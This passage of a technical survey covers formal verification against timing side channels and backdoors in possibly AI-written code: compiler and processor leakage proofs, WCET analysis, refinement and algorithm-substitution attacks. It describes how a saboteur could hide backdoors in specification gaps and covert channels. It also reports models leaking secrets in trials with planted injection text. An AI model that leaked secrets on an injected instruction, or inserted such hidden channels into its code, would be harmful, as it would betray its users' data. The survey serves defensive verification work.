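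The intrinsic apparently wasn't included in LLVM 23.1, released in the summer of 2026. LLVM developers were still revising the Clang part in May. A commit from around August adds the internal instruction with a branch-free fallback, but the *Clang Release Notes* for 23.1 don't list the intrinsic among the new built-in functions, and LLVM's notes on its intermediate code don't mention the instruction. Neither list is presented as complete.

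### Proving that compilation adds no leak

A compiler works in a series of passes, each of which makes one kind of change. To prove that a pass preserves constant time, one can define a function g and prove that, for every run,

```
trace of the compiled program = g(trace of the source program)
```

The function g may depend on the program's code, but its only input from the run is the source trace. If two runs of the source program have equal traces, g returns the same compiled trace for both, so a constant-time program stays constant time. A program that already leaks doesn't leak anything more after compilation, because anyone who knows the source trace could compute the compiled one.

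For many passes, g is easy to describe. If a pass deletes a read whose result the program never uses, g deletes the matching entry from the trace. If the processor has too few registers and a pass moves some variables to the stack, g inserts the reads and writes of their stack slots. The functions for successive passes compose, so for three passes the machine code's trace is g3(g2(g1(k))), where k is the source trace.

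No such function exists for the table lookup that Clang broke. The source trace is the same eight reads whether the secret is 2 or 5, but the compiled traces differ, so g would have to return two different results for the same trace. An attempt to prove that this optimization preserves constant time would fail at that point.

CompCert is a verified C compiler, with a proof in Coq that compiled programs behave as their source code requires. Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and others modified it slightly to remove possible sources of leakage, added leakage traces to the semantics of its languages, and proved that the new version preserves constant time. They reused much of the original correctness proof. Barthe's team ported 17 of CompCert's 20 passes, according to Conoly and colleagues. The proof covers ordinary C, but CompCert optimizes less aggressively than GCC or LLVM. Someone still has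 to prove that the source program is constant time, because the compiler only preserves that property.

Jasmin is a programming language designed for fast cryptographic code. The programmer decides which variables go into registers and can use individual processor instructions, but also has loops, functions and named variables. The compiler makes fewer choices than a C compiler, so its behaviour is easier to predict and verify. Its developers proved in Coq that it preserves both a program's results and its constant-time property, using functions that map the source program's leakage to the compiled program's leakage. Programmers have to learn a new language and write code for a particular type of processor, but that may be less of an obstacle if an AI writes the code.

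### Choices that the compiler may make

The constant-time version of CompCert relies on languages in which the same input always produces the same trace. Many specifications are looser and may, for example, let the compiler decide where in memory to put a temporary buffer. Conoly and colleagues work out what constant time should mean for programs with such specifications.

They write p ⇓ Q to mean that the program p always finishes, and that its outcome satisfies Q however the open choices turn out. An outcome includes a log t of inputs and outputs and a leakage trace k. Their specification for a program that reads a username u and a passphrase s, and may leak the username but not the passphrase, is

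```
∃f.  p ⇓ { (t, k)  |  ∃u, s.  t = [IN u; IN s]  and  k = f(u) }
```

In words, there is a function f such that, in every run, the program reads a username u and then a passphrase, and its leakage trace is f(u). Because f is chosen before the inputs, the same f must work for every passphrase. If the username is "alice", the trace must be f(alice) whether the passphrase is "building" or "computer".

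Suppose f came after s instead:

```
p ⇓ { (t, k)  |  ∃u, s, f.  t = [IN u; IN s]  and  k = f(u) }
```

Now each run can have its own f. For the run with "building", f can be the constant function that returns that run's trace for every username. The run with "computer" can use a different constant function. Every program that reads the two inputs and stops would meet this specification, even if it leaked the whole passphrase.

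The first version avoids a difficulty from the previous section, where checking runs individually could not distinguish a program with a fixed trace from one whose trace depends on a secret. Once the person writing the proof has chosen a function f that all runs share, each run can be checked against f separately, so the proof never has to compare two runs.

This specification is too strict once the compiler has choices. Suppose the program copies the passphrase into a temporary buffer. The buffer's address appears in the trace, but the source program doesn't determine it. Two runs with the username "alice" could use different addresses, and then no single f(alice) would match both, although neither address reveals the passphrase. Allowing any address would be too lenient, because the compiler could then produce code that derives the address from the passphrase.

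One of the solutions that Conoly and colleagues offer is to add an oracle, a function that makes the open choices. The oracle sees only the leakage trace so far, and the program has to meet its specification for every possible oracle, with an f that may differ from one oracle to another. If the trace before the buffer depends only on the username, the oracle's choice of address can't depend on anything else that the user typed. The compiler may choose whatever address is convenient, but its correctness proof has to show that an oracle could have made the same choice. (A saboteur could exploit the same kind of freedom on purpose, as a covert channel.)

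Conoly and colleagues proved this property for the compiler of Bedrock2, a language similar to C, and used it on several cryptographic routines. The result is a single Coq theorem about the RISC-V machine code. Readers have to trust the model of RISC-V, which defines what each instruction leaks, but not the compiler or the semantics of Bedrock2, because a mistake in either would make the final proof fail.

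The theorem covers only programs that finish, although Conoly and colleagues expect it can be extended to servers that run forever. The compiler has just six passes and does little optimization beyond removing dead code and assigning registers. The theorem also stops at the machine code, so a physical processor could leak more than the model records.

### Carrying time and memory bounds down

A proof about source code can bound the number of function calls or loop iterations, but the compiler determines how many bytes a call needs and how many instructions an iteration takes.

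Quentin Carbonneaux, Jan Hoffmann and others solved this for stack space with a version of CompCert. The user proves a bound that contains an unknown number M(f) for each function f, the size of its stack frame. If main calls f and then g, and neither calls anything else, the bound is

```
M(main) + max(M(f), M(g))
```

The compiler then fills in the frame sizes. If the frames take 16, 40 and 24 bytes, the program needs 16 + 40 = 56 bytes. Carbonneaux and colleagues proved that compilation preserves the relevant properties of the sequence of calls and returns, so the bound holds for the x86 assembly code. An automatic analyser finds bounds for programs without recursion, and a person can prove the others in a program logic. The method covers only the stack, so a program with a certified bound can still use up the heap or run forever.

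The correctness theorem for the compiler of CakeML, a functional language with automatic memory management, guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source program, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. A server whose source code provably answers every request might therefore stop answering once compiled. To address this, Alejandro Gómez-Londoño and colleagues developed a cost semantics for space, which is defined on one of the compiler's intermediate languages and measures the stack and the data that the program can still reach. Proving that a program stays within a given limit in this semantics guarantees that the machine code will never stop for lack of memory when it has that much. Their soundness proof also covers CakeML's garbage collector, the part of the runtime that frees unused memory. By contrast, none of the theorems about lean-zip covered its runtime,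 which contained a fault.

Running time is harder to carry down, because even the same instruction can take longer on one occasion than another. CerCo, a European research project that began in 2010, produced a C compiler that reports execution times back to the source code. The compiler places labels in the source program so that every loop contains at least one, and keeps track of them during translation. It then adds up the clock cycles of the machine instructions that belong to each label and writes the totals into a copy of the source code. The annotated password check might look like this:

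```
cost = cost + 30
for i = 1 to 8:
    cost = cost + 12
    (compare letter i)
```

A person or a tool can now prove at source level that the cost never exceeds 30 + 8 × 12 = 126, which means the machine code takes at most 126 cycles. Jasmin's compiler proof can also extend a similar cost measure to the compiled code, because a trace that records every branch also determines how often each instruction runs.

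CerCo could give exact cycle counts because it compiled for the 8051, a simple microcontroller that has no cache and runs each instruction in a known number of cycles. On a processor with a cache, a load can take a few cycles or a few hundred, depending on what ran before it. A fixed cycle count for each label would have to cover the slowest case every time, so the bound could be many times the real running time.

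## Do the proofs hold on a real processor?

A proof that machine code is constant time compares leakage traces, and a trace contains only what someone assumed the processor reveals. If the processor reveals anything else, the proof is still valid but the program can leak. Time bounds have a similar weakness, because they count steps whose duration depends on the hardware.

### What a trace can leave out

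Suppose a processor's multiplier takes one cycle if either number is zero and several cycles otherwise. Suppose a version of the repaired password check multiplies each letter's difference by a nonzero constant before combining the results. The check's branches and memory addresses are the same for every password, so it passes a constant-time proof if the trace ignores multiplications. But a correct letter has a difference of zero, so each one makes the check a few cycles faster, and an attacker can again find the letters one at a time.

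The developers of the verified library HACL* assumed that integer multiplication takes constant time. Lau notes that on some ARM and 32-bit x86 processors it doesn't. Adding the multiplied numbers to the trace would expose the leak.

Speculative execution is harder to deal with. A read from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, and if a branch depends on the result, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results of the extra instructions, but their effects on the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, remain. The Spectre attack exploits this in code such as

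```
if x < length(A):
    y = B[64 × A[x]]
```

The attacker first runs this code with valid positions x, so that the processor predicts that the test will succeed. The attacker then supplies an x beyond the end of A, at the location of a secret byte. Before the test finishes, the processor reads the byte and uses it to choose an address in B. When the test fails, the processor discards y, but the data from B stays in the cache. If the secret byte is 83, for example, B[5312] is now in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible places, and the fast one reveals the byte. The old paging attacks on passwords worked in much the same way, with main memory in place of the cache and the disk in place of main memory.

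The leakage trace of that last call has a single entry, Branch(false), whatever the secret byte is, so the code is constant time by the usual definition. According to Lau, nearly every high-performance processor sold since the mid-1990s was vulnerable to such attacks when researchers disclosed them in 2018.

Two other effects depend on the data. Many processors lower their clock speed when they draw too much power, and their power use depends partly on the numbers they process. The same number of cycles can then take longer with one key than with another. Some processors look for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetch the data at those addresses in advance. A secret that resembles an address can then affect the cache, even if the program never uses it as one.

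### Dividing the work with a contract

Programmers can't rule out such effects on their own, because chip makers publish few details of their designs and may change them in the next model. A hardware-software contract lists what a processor may reveal through timing when it runs a given instruction. The programmer proves that no secret affects anything on that list, and the chip designer proves that the processor reveals nothing else.

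Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a formal version. Let s1 and s2 be two starting states that may differ in their registers and memory, but not in hidden parts such as caches. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every such pair,

```
if    contract trace from s1 = contract trace from s2
then  timing from s1 = timing from s2
```

where the timing is everything an attacker can observe in each clock cycle. If a program's contract trace is the same for every secret, its timing must be too.

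In one of Reineke's examples, a processor takes 32 cycles for a division, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which division reveals only the number being divided is wrong for this processor, because 0/0 takes one cycle and 0/42 takes 32. If division reveals the divisor instead, the contract is correct but stricter than necessary, since it forbids dividing by a secret that is always at least 2. A contract under which division reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 is also correct, and it allows such divisions.

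*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) describes contracts whose traces also include instructions that the processor runs after a wrong prediction, so programmers have to keep secrets out of that part of the trace too. Alternatively, hardware designers can build processors that satisfy the traditional constant-time contract even when they speculate.

Arm and Intel now list instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they process, as long as software turns on a special mode. RISC-V has a similar list but requires no such mode. Reineke points out that these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express the guarantees precisely as contracts.

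### Separate machines in one

In a 2026 thesis, Lau distinguishes two kinds of leak. In one, information passes between programs on the same machine through parts they share, such as caches. MTIsolation is Lau's method for excluding these leaks.

Its specification describes an imaginary system in which every program runs on its own machine, and the machines can communicate only through listed channels. When a processor core switches to another program, the imaginary system replaces the old machine with a new one, which receives only listed information. The real hardware is secure if its outputs match those of such a system in every cycle. The specification doesn't mention caches or any known attack, so the proof also covers undiscovered ways for programs to interfere with each other through shared parts.

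Lau designed and verified a two-core RISC-V processor. It has to give up some efficient ways of sharing:

- Each program has its own regions of memory, and a security monitor blocks requests for any others.
- The cores take turns at the shared memory port on a fixed schedule. A core has to wait for its turn even if the other core doesn't need the port, because otherwise its waiting time would reveal what the other core was doing.
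- Before a core switches programs, it finishes the instructions under way and clears leftover state, including its caches.

Clearing the caches one line at a time is slow. A faster design could count the switches, store the current count with each cache line and ignore any line with an old count. But the counter eventually overflows and starts again, which makes very old lines look current. Lau notes that tests might miss this fault, but the specification rules it out.

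The version with caches has 2,850 lines of hardware description, a 280-line specification and 17,750 lines of proof, or about six lines of proof for each line of the design. Checking the proof takes just under half an hour. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no changes to the specification or the hand-written proof. Adding the caches took three to four weeks.

Isolation requires nothing of the programs, so it also works against malicious ones. A program on this processor can't signal to an accomplice by varying how heavily it uses the memory port, as Lampson's malicious service could with the disk. However, the proof doesn't show that the processor computes correct results, and part of the proof relies on an unverified translation and an automatic solver. The time it takes to clear the caches can also depend on what the program did. Lau says padding that time to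 a fixed length would be simple to specify but might be too slow.

### Timing that reveals only what the contract allows

The early-stopping password check leaks even on a machine of its own. To exclude this second kind of leak, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, verify a processor against a contract. The contract allows the processor to reveal its instructions, the outcomes of branches, the addresses of reads and writes, and whether either number in a multiplication is zero. They prove that there is a fixed function LT such that, for every program and every secret,

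```
timing = LT(public inputs, contract trace)
```

LT does the same job as the function g in the proofs about compilers, so if no secret affects the contract trace, none affects the timing.

To show that LT exists, the proof uses a second copy of the processor that has no access to secrets. Its data memory initially holds only dummy values. Whenever its next step depends on real data, for example at a branch, it gets the answer from the contract trace. For a multiplication, the trace provides only one bit, which records whether either of the real numbers was zero. If so, the copy multiplies zeros. Otherwise, it multiplies numbers with every bit set. If the two processors provably stay in step, the timing can't depend on data that the copy doesn't have.

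A processor vulnerable to Spectre would fail this proof. The contract trace covers only instructions that the program actually executes, so it doesn't contain the address of the speculative read from B. The copy couldn't reproduce that read, and the two processors would fall out of sync. The processor that Lau and colleagues verified avoids the problem by speculating very little. It predicts which instruction to fetch next, but doesn't execute that instruction until it has confirmed the prediction.

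The instruction set also leaves some choices open, such as exactly when the processor responds to an interrupt. These choices could become a covert channel if, for example, the processor responded at once when a secret bit is 0 and later when it is 1. Granite requires such choices to depend only on public information, much as Conoly and colleagues do for the compiler's choices.

Lau and colleagues found a mistake in the contract while trying to prove all this. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so a secret written there can affect which instructions run next. The first version didn't list writes to this register, and they couldn't complete the proof until they added these writes. Conoly and colleagues' proof for RISC-V software hadn't accounted for this leak either.

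Lau and colleagues then took an existing C version of the Salsa20 encryption method, compiled it with an ordinary compiler and checked the machine code with a small verified analyser. This gave them a single theorem that the program's timing on their processor doesn't depend on the key or the message. A mistake in the contract could no longer invalidate this theorem, because with such a mistake the proofs on either side of the contract wouldn't fit together. Readers still have to trust the model of memory, the proof checker and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language.

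The processor has one core, supports only part of the RISC-V instruction set and can't change its own program. Lau and colleagues haven't verified a cache for it. They assume memory's response time may depend on addresses but not on the stored data. The theorem counts clock cycles, so it doesn't cover power use or clock speeds that vary with the data. No processor yet has both the MTIsolation and the Granite proof, and Lau suggests combining them as a next step.

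### Proving a whole device

A hardware security module is a small, separate computer that guards a secret, such as the key an organisation uses to sign certificates. An attacker who takes over the main computer can send requests to the module but can't read its memory. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) proves that such devices leak nothing. The proof extends from the application's specification down to the circuits.

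The specification for a module that signs certificates is 40 lines long and has no operation that returns the signing key. The implementation has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. According to the proof, someone who controls the module's input wires and watches its output wires in every clock cycle learns nothing beyond what the specification allows.

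This covers leaks that don't involve branches or addresses. One of Athalye's examples is a module that releases a secret only for the right PIN and refuses to answer after ten wrong guesses. If it reports a wrong guess before saving the new count, an attacker can cut the power between the two steps and guess again. Athalye notes that the iPhone 5s had this kind of fault.

Each of Athalye's proofs covers one application on one hardware platform and shows that the application gives correct answers and doesn't leak. A Granite proof for a processor applies to every program that meets the contract, but the Salsa20 theorem doesn't show that the program encrypts correctly. Athalye's modules use Ibex and PicoRV32, two small open-source RISC-V processors.

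### The distance to commercial processors

Lau calls the processors in the thesis "embedded-class", meaning the kind found in small devices. Processors in laptops and servers have several levels of cache, run instructions out of order and execute many of them speculatively. For these, Lau expects the main difficulty to be proving that they compute correct results, which Granite's method requires.

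Some automated tools avoid this difficulty by assuming correct results. According to Reineke, a tool called LeaVe has verified contracts for three simple processors, including Ibex. The method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) has handled a simple out-of-order processor, although the paper says scaling up remains a challenge. Another tool, VeloCT, can analyse BOOM, a more complex open-source design. But it only finds instructions that are safe to use with secret data, and programs limited to those instructions couldn't branch or access memory at all.

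Outside researchers can't verify most commercial processors because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks the processors are probably too complex for current methods even when the manufacturers do the verifying. Researchers therefore test finished chips. A tool called Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs with the same contract trace, runs them and looks for differences that an attacker could observe. Researchers have found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way, but testing can't rule out others.

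A constant-time proof for AI-written code on a laptop or server therefore assumes that the processor satisfies a contract, which nobody has proved for that processor. Running the few operations that handle a key on a small verified device could avoid this assumption.

### From steps to seconds

Turning a bound in steps into a bound in seconds requires worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis, which calculates an upper limit on the time a program takes on a particular processor. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on the operating-system kernel seL4, explains in *WCET* that the analysis has to examine the executable code to avoid relying on assumptions about the compiler. The analysis finds the possible paths through the code and puts an upper limit on how many times each loop can run. It also needs a model of the caches and of the pipeline, in which the processor works on several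 instructions at once, to put an upper limit on the time each stretch of code takes. A solver then finds the slowest path.

A cache model can make the proven time limit much lower. The repaired password check reads 16 letters. If a read takes one cycle from the cache and 100 from main memory, an analysis without a cache model has to allow 16 × 100 = 1,600 cycles for the reads. If an analysis with a cache model can prove that each password fits in one cache line that stays in the cache, only the first read from each password is slow, and the limit falls to 2 × 100 + 14 × 1 = 214 cycles.

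The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, but that proof doesn't limit its running time. In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), Blackham, Shi and colleagues calculated how long the kernel could keep an interrupt waiting on an ARM processor. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and they set limits for its 56 loops by hand. The functional proof helped by showing that the kernel never enters an infinite loop. Their model left out the second-level cache, branch prediction and speculative prefetching, so they switched these off in the hardware. The remaining data and instruction caches, 32 KiB each, replaced their contents at random, and the analysis could rely on only a quarter of each cache. In 2017, Sewell, Kam and Heiser replaced the hand-set loop limits with proved ones.

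This guarantee later lapsed. The kernel changed, the analysis tool was no longer maintained, and Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, although it later resumed for its simpler processors. Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, wrote in 2021 that the affected processors were no longer usable for systems that must never miss a deadline. He also rejected measurements as a substitute. Blackham and colleagues had noted that the limits measured for another system, RTLinux, were later disproved.

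In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues reported in July 2026 that a new tool could analyse the whole kernel for 64-bit RISC-V in about three hours. The tool gives a limit of 21 million cycles, but this is only a rough indication, because the researchers used placeholder instruction times and assumed that no loop runs more than ten times. Some of the kernel's loops go through queues of varying length, so their real limits depend on the system's configuration.

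Sillitoe and colleagues are studying CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, to get real instruction times. They simulate each of its calculating units with random inputs and record the longest time. A model checker then tries to prove that no input takes longer, and produces a counterexample if one does. The team expects to finish in early 2027.

### Protection without a full hardware model

The developers of seL4 are also working on time protection, which prevents programs from affecting each other's timing through shared hardware. They want to prove that an operating system can provide it even if nobody outside the chip maker knows exactly how the processor works. For this, they need to know which instructions might change hidden state that affects timing, and have a way to divide that state between programs or reset it.

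The operating system can divide a cache by giving each program memory that maps to a different part of it. It has to reset other state, such as branch predictions, whenever it switches programs. It also needs an accurate clock so that it can start the next program at a fixed time and hide how long the reset took. MTIsolation divides and resets state in similar ways, but its proof is for a known circuit.

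Time protection works only if the processor provides the necessary instructions. Ge, Yarom and Heiser therefore called for a new hardware-software contract in 2018. Lau reports that Wistoff and colleagues have since implemented an instruction that resets processor state that can affect timing. In their experiments, timing no longer depended on what had run before, and the slowdown was small.

By 2021 the seL4 developers had begun to formalise the argument. Like MTIsolation, time protection doesn't stop a program from revealing its own secrets through its running time. It also can't cover hidden state that the chip maker hasn't documented at all. Researchers can search a processor for undocumented instructions, but they can't know whether they have found them all.

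## Which backdoors would these checks catch, and which would they miss?

A saboteur who expects the code to be checked with a proof has to put the backdoor in behavior the proof doesn't cover. The table sorts backdoors by what they affect.

| What the backdoor disturbs | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| An output, on a rare trigger | A login accepts one extra password | A functional proof, if the specification covers every input |
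| Time or memory, on a rare input | One request keeps a server busy for hours | A worst-case resource bound |
| Timing, depending on a secret | A password check stops at the first wrong letter | A constant-time proof, if the labels are right |
| Calls to other code | A controller also sends its data elsewhere | Rules on effects and data flow |
| A choice that the specification leaves open | The order of search results encodes a key | A specification that permits only one output, or a proof that the choice ignores secrets |
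| The labels on the data | A key carries the label "public" | Review of the labels |
| The specification itself | It requires a weak algorithm | Review of the specification |
| Something the hardware model leaves out | Power use varies with a key | A better model, or keeping observers away |

### Wrong answers on a trigger

Suppose a login accepts the right password and one other string that its author chose. The specification says to return true exactly when the guess equals the password, so the program violates it for only that other string. If the string has eight lowercase letters, a million random guesses of that form have about one chance in 209,000 of including it. An attempt to prove the program correct fails however unlikely testing is to find the string.

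But many specifications don't cover every input. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how a malicious developer could use these gaps and still deliver a valid proof. For example, the specification of a function that returns the first item of a list may not cover empty lists, since they have no first item. The function could then return a secret when given an empty list and still meet its specification. Forbidding calls with an empty list helps only if someone verifies the callers too. The condition exists only in the proof, so unverified code can still pass an empty list to the finished program.

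In another example, a file system's specification defines what happens when a user reads a file that exists, but not when the file is missing. The file system could then respond to a request for a missing file in any way, including by copying a secret to where the developer can read it. Jaeger and Hardin recommend a total specification, which defines what happens in every case, even if it only requires that nothing change.

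A functional proof can also miss what happens in the middle of an operation. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. They use the B method, which industry has applied to safety systems and which requires such a rule to hold before and after each operation but not during it. An operation could therefore open both doors, wait, and lock one again before it ends. The specification has to cover the intermediate states to rule this out, much as a leakage trace covers every memory access.

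### Rare inputs with a huge cost

A worst-case bound holds for every input of a given size, so no trigger can make the program exceed it. A saboteur can still slow the program down within the bound. Suppose a sorting routine normally takes about n log n steps, but the proof only establishes a limit of n². For a million items, the routine would normally take about 20 million steps, but a trigger could make it take 10^12, which is 50,000 times as many, without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, the bound has to be close to the number of steps the routine would need without a backdoor.

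A simple rule can sometimes replace calculating memory use. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) mentions a formally verified checker that ensures smart-card programs never allocate memory inside a loop, which keeps their memory use bounded.

### Why a time limit doesn't stop a timing leak

A constant-time proof catches timing that varies with a key. A plain time limit is easier to enforce, but it only slightly restricts how much a program can reveal through its timing.

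Suppose a program may finish at any moment within one second, and an observer can measure when it finishes to the nearest millisecond. The observer can distinguish about 1,000 finishing times, so one run can send

```
log2(1000) ≈ 10 bits
```

and a 256-bit key takes 26 runs. At one run per second, that is ten times the rate that the Orange Book's guideline treated as acceptable in most settings. A stricter limit doesn't help much, because the number of bits depends only on the logarithm of the limit:

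| Time limit | Finishing times the observer can distinguish | Bits per run | Runs to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 9.97 | 26 |
| 100 milliseconds | 100 | 6.64 | 39 |
| 10 milliseconds | 10 | 3.32 | 78 |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter only triples the number of runs. A more precise clock helps the attacker. If the observer can measure microseconds, the code can leak about 20 bits per run under the one-second limit, so 13 runs are enough.

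A fixed response time removes this channel. A trusted component holds the answer back and releases it exactly one second after the request. This works only if the program has a proved time bound, because otherwise an answer might not be ready in time, and the delay could leak information. Users also wait a hundred times as long as necessary if the answer is usually ready after 10 milliseconds. A fixed response time hides only when the program finishes, not its effects on the cache.

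Systems that can't tolerate the full wait can accept limited leakage instead. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a wrapper that delays a program's outputs to limit how much information their timing can leak. Whoever runs the program can choose the limit, but a lower one slows the program more. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends the approach to systems that exchange messages with their users, and leakage then grows at most logarithmically under certain assumptions. The basic wrapper treats the program as a black box, so it is useful for code that nobody has managed to verify.

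### Calls that no contract mentions

A function's contract specifies what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. A program can satisfy all of its functions' contracts and still send a copy of its data to somebody else.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software for Scania trucks. The trucks' control units run small C modules. A scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and the module typically reads values from a shared database, does some calculations and writes the results back. The tool Frama-C can prove that a module fulfils its functional contracts, but the module could still make an unwanted call to another module, because those contracts may not cover the call's effects.

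Amilon and colleagues therefore add 17 rules, 11 for control flow and six for data flow. Each module also gets an interface contract that lists the calls it may make. For a module that monitors a sensor and switches a warning on or off, it looks roughly like this:

```
module tmon
  others may call:   tmon_init, tmon_step
  tmon may call:     tmon_sens_create, tmon_sens_read,
                     tmon_warn_create, tmon_warn_write, update_sat
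  order:             tmon_warn_create before tmon_warn_write
```

In a faulty version of this module, one line calls xmon_warn_write, which controls a different warning. The checker, VerNFR, rejects it because the function is not on the list of allowed functions.

Several of the rules are meant to stop a program from getting around such a list. A module may not use function pointers, which make it hard to tell which function a call leads to. It may not share global variables with other modules. Fixed memory addresses, pointer arithmetic and pointer casts are also banned, since they could let a module exchange data with another without calling anything.

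VerNFR doesn't yet check the rules on pointer arithmetic and casts, or the order of calls, and these gaps matter more against a malicious author than a careless one. The functional contracts partly make up for this, because they can list the memory that a function may change.

Writing an interface contract took about one day per module, out of roughly two weeks for all the specification and verification. Amilon and colleagues tried VerNFR on two Scania modules, one that monitors the steering fluid and one that blocks the gearbox when the motor might overspeed. Scania's own code passed for both modules, as did all six versions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, including two that Sonnet wrote without seeing the interface contract. However, Frama-C ran out of time on all three AI-written versions of the steering-fluid module. Nobody had asked the models to sabotage anything, so the results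 show that ordinary AI-written code can follow the rules, but not how much malicious code VerNFR would catch.

A list of permitted calls also doesn't restrict what data a program passes to them. A module that is allowed to write to the shared database could write a secret there. Preventing this requires rules that track where the secret goes.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds such rules into the types of Scala, a programming language. An AI agent writes short Scala programs to carry out its tasks. To use a file or the network, a program needs a capability, which is a value that grants permission, and the type of each function records which capabilities it uses. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process the contents only with functions that use no capabilities. Such a function can count the words in a secret document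 but can't send them anywhere, and its result stays in the wrapper. The compiler checks these rules before a program runs and rejects any program that breaks them. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature to prevent generated code without a network capability from sending out what it reads, even if that material contains a malicious instruction for the model to send it.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models with malicious requests and with ordinary tasks containing planted text designed to extract secrets. In 131 trials per model, no secret appeared in the output when the wrapper was in use. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

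The guarantee covers only data that someone has marked as secret, and it doesn't cover external commands that a Scala program starts. Odersky and colleagues also exclude timing, and note that a program could reveal one bit of information by taking longer on some secrets than on others.

### The refinement paradox

A program can also hide a secret in an output it is supposed to send if the specification permits more than one output. For example, the order of the 20 search results can carry 61 bits.

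An implementation is called a refinement of its specification if everything it does is something the specification allows. Suppose a program knows a secret bit h, and its specification says only that it must output 0 or 1. Here are two programs that meet it:

| Secret bit h | Specification allows | Program A outputs | Program B outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

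The specification reveals nothing about h, because it allows both outputs for both values. Program A reveals nothing either, but program B, which is just as correct, outputs the secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives a similar example and cites Jacob, who showed in 1989 that a correct implementation of a secure specification can be insecure. Researchers call this the refinement paradox.

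It arises because noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning a requirement on the set of runs rather than on each run separately. Refinement removes some of the runs that the specification allows. A requirement on single runs still holds, because every remaining run already met it. But secrecy can depend on the runs that refinement removes. An output of 1 reveals nothing about h as long as the program could have produced it for either value of h. Program B no longer has a run in which h is 0 and the output is 1, so anyone who sees a 1 knows h.

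Barthe notes that the usual definition of a correct compiler relies on refinement, so a compiler can meet this definition without preserving security. The same problem affects systems whose parts run in parallel. In an example from *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), two versions of a send operation refine the same secure specification, but one lets the sender learn something about the receiver that should stay hidden. Mantel (2001) proposes restricted forms of refinement that preserve secrecy.

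One defence is a specification that allows only one output for each input. Jaeger and Hardin describe a login system with an operation that lists all accounts in any order. A malicious developer could make the order depend on the administrator's password. Requiring ascending order would prevent this, but they consider it impractical to specify every output so completely. Most of the specification languages they discuss can't express that a specification is complete, and a complete one can become incomplete when programmers choose how to represent the data. For instance, storing a set as a list introduces an order that the specification doesn't fix.

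The other defence is to leave the choice open and prove that it ignores secrets. For the login system, the specification can require that there is a fixed function f with

```
output = f(set of accounts)
```

The developer may choose any f, and therefore any order, but f does not take the password as an input. Jaeger and Hardin point out that this restricts only the result, so the program could still take longer for some passwords than for others. Conoly and colleagues apply the same idea to the leakage trace, and this also rules out such delays if they show up in the trace. They stress that each program needs its own rules about which inputs may influence which choices.

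Such a proof protects only secrets that the program receives when it runs. If the author knows a secret while writing the program, f can contain that secret. AI agents that write code often have access to a whole project directory, which may include passwords and keys. The remedy is to keep those secrets away from the agent.

### Encryption that gives away its own key

Encrypting the same message twice should give different results, and most encryption schemes ensure this by having the program add a random number. The specification may require every value to be equally likely, but nobody can tell from the output whether the program meets this requirement, because a number that looks random may contain information that only an attacker can read. A 128-bit number in each message is large enough to leak a 256-bit key in two messages, whereas the timing channel above needs 26 runs.

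Adam Young and Moti Yung began to study such attacks in the 1990s and called the subject kleptography. After Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance in 2013, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, precisely defined algorithm-substitution attacks on encryption with a shared key. In such an attack, the attacker replaces the encryption program with one that contains an extra key, and can use that key to learn secrets from the encrypted messages. The users know their own keys but not the extra one, and can't distinguish the messages from those the original program would produce.

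Bellare and colleagues show that such attacks work against most common schemes, including ones used in the internet protocols TLS, IPsec and SSH. The vulnerable schemes use random numbers and keep no record of earlier messages. Ateniese and colleagues extended the model to digital signatures, according to *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017). The 2017 paper establishes a strict relationship between these attacks and steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside harmless-looking ones.

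Bellare and colleagues' defence is to remove random choices from encryption. For example, the sender and receiver can each keep a counter and use it instead of a random number, so that repeated messages still look different once encrypted. They also require that, for a given key, message and counter value, only one encrypted message decrypts correctly. A replacement program's messages must always decrypt correctly or users may notice, so it has to output exactly what the original program would, which leaves no room for a hidden message. They also show how to convert widely used schemes such as GCM to this form without losing efficiency.

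Critics objected that this result depends on the replacement program's messages always decrypting correctly. A program whose messages decrypt incorrectly only for a few inputs known to the attacker would pass ordinary tests. A functional proof removes this weakness because it can establish that decryption recovers the message for every key, message and counter value.

Bellare and colleagues leave timing out of their model and acknowledge that a program could still leak a key through the timing of its messages. Their defence therefore also needs a constant-time proof or a fixed schedule for sending messages.

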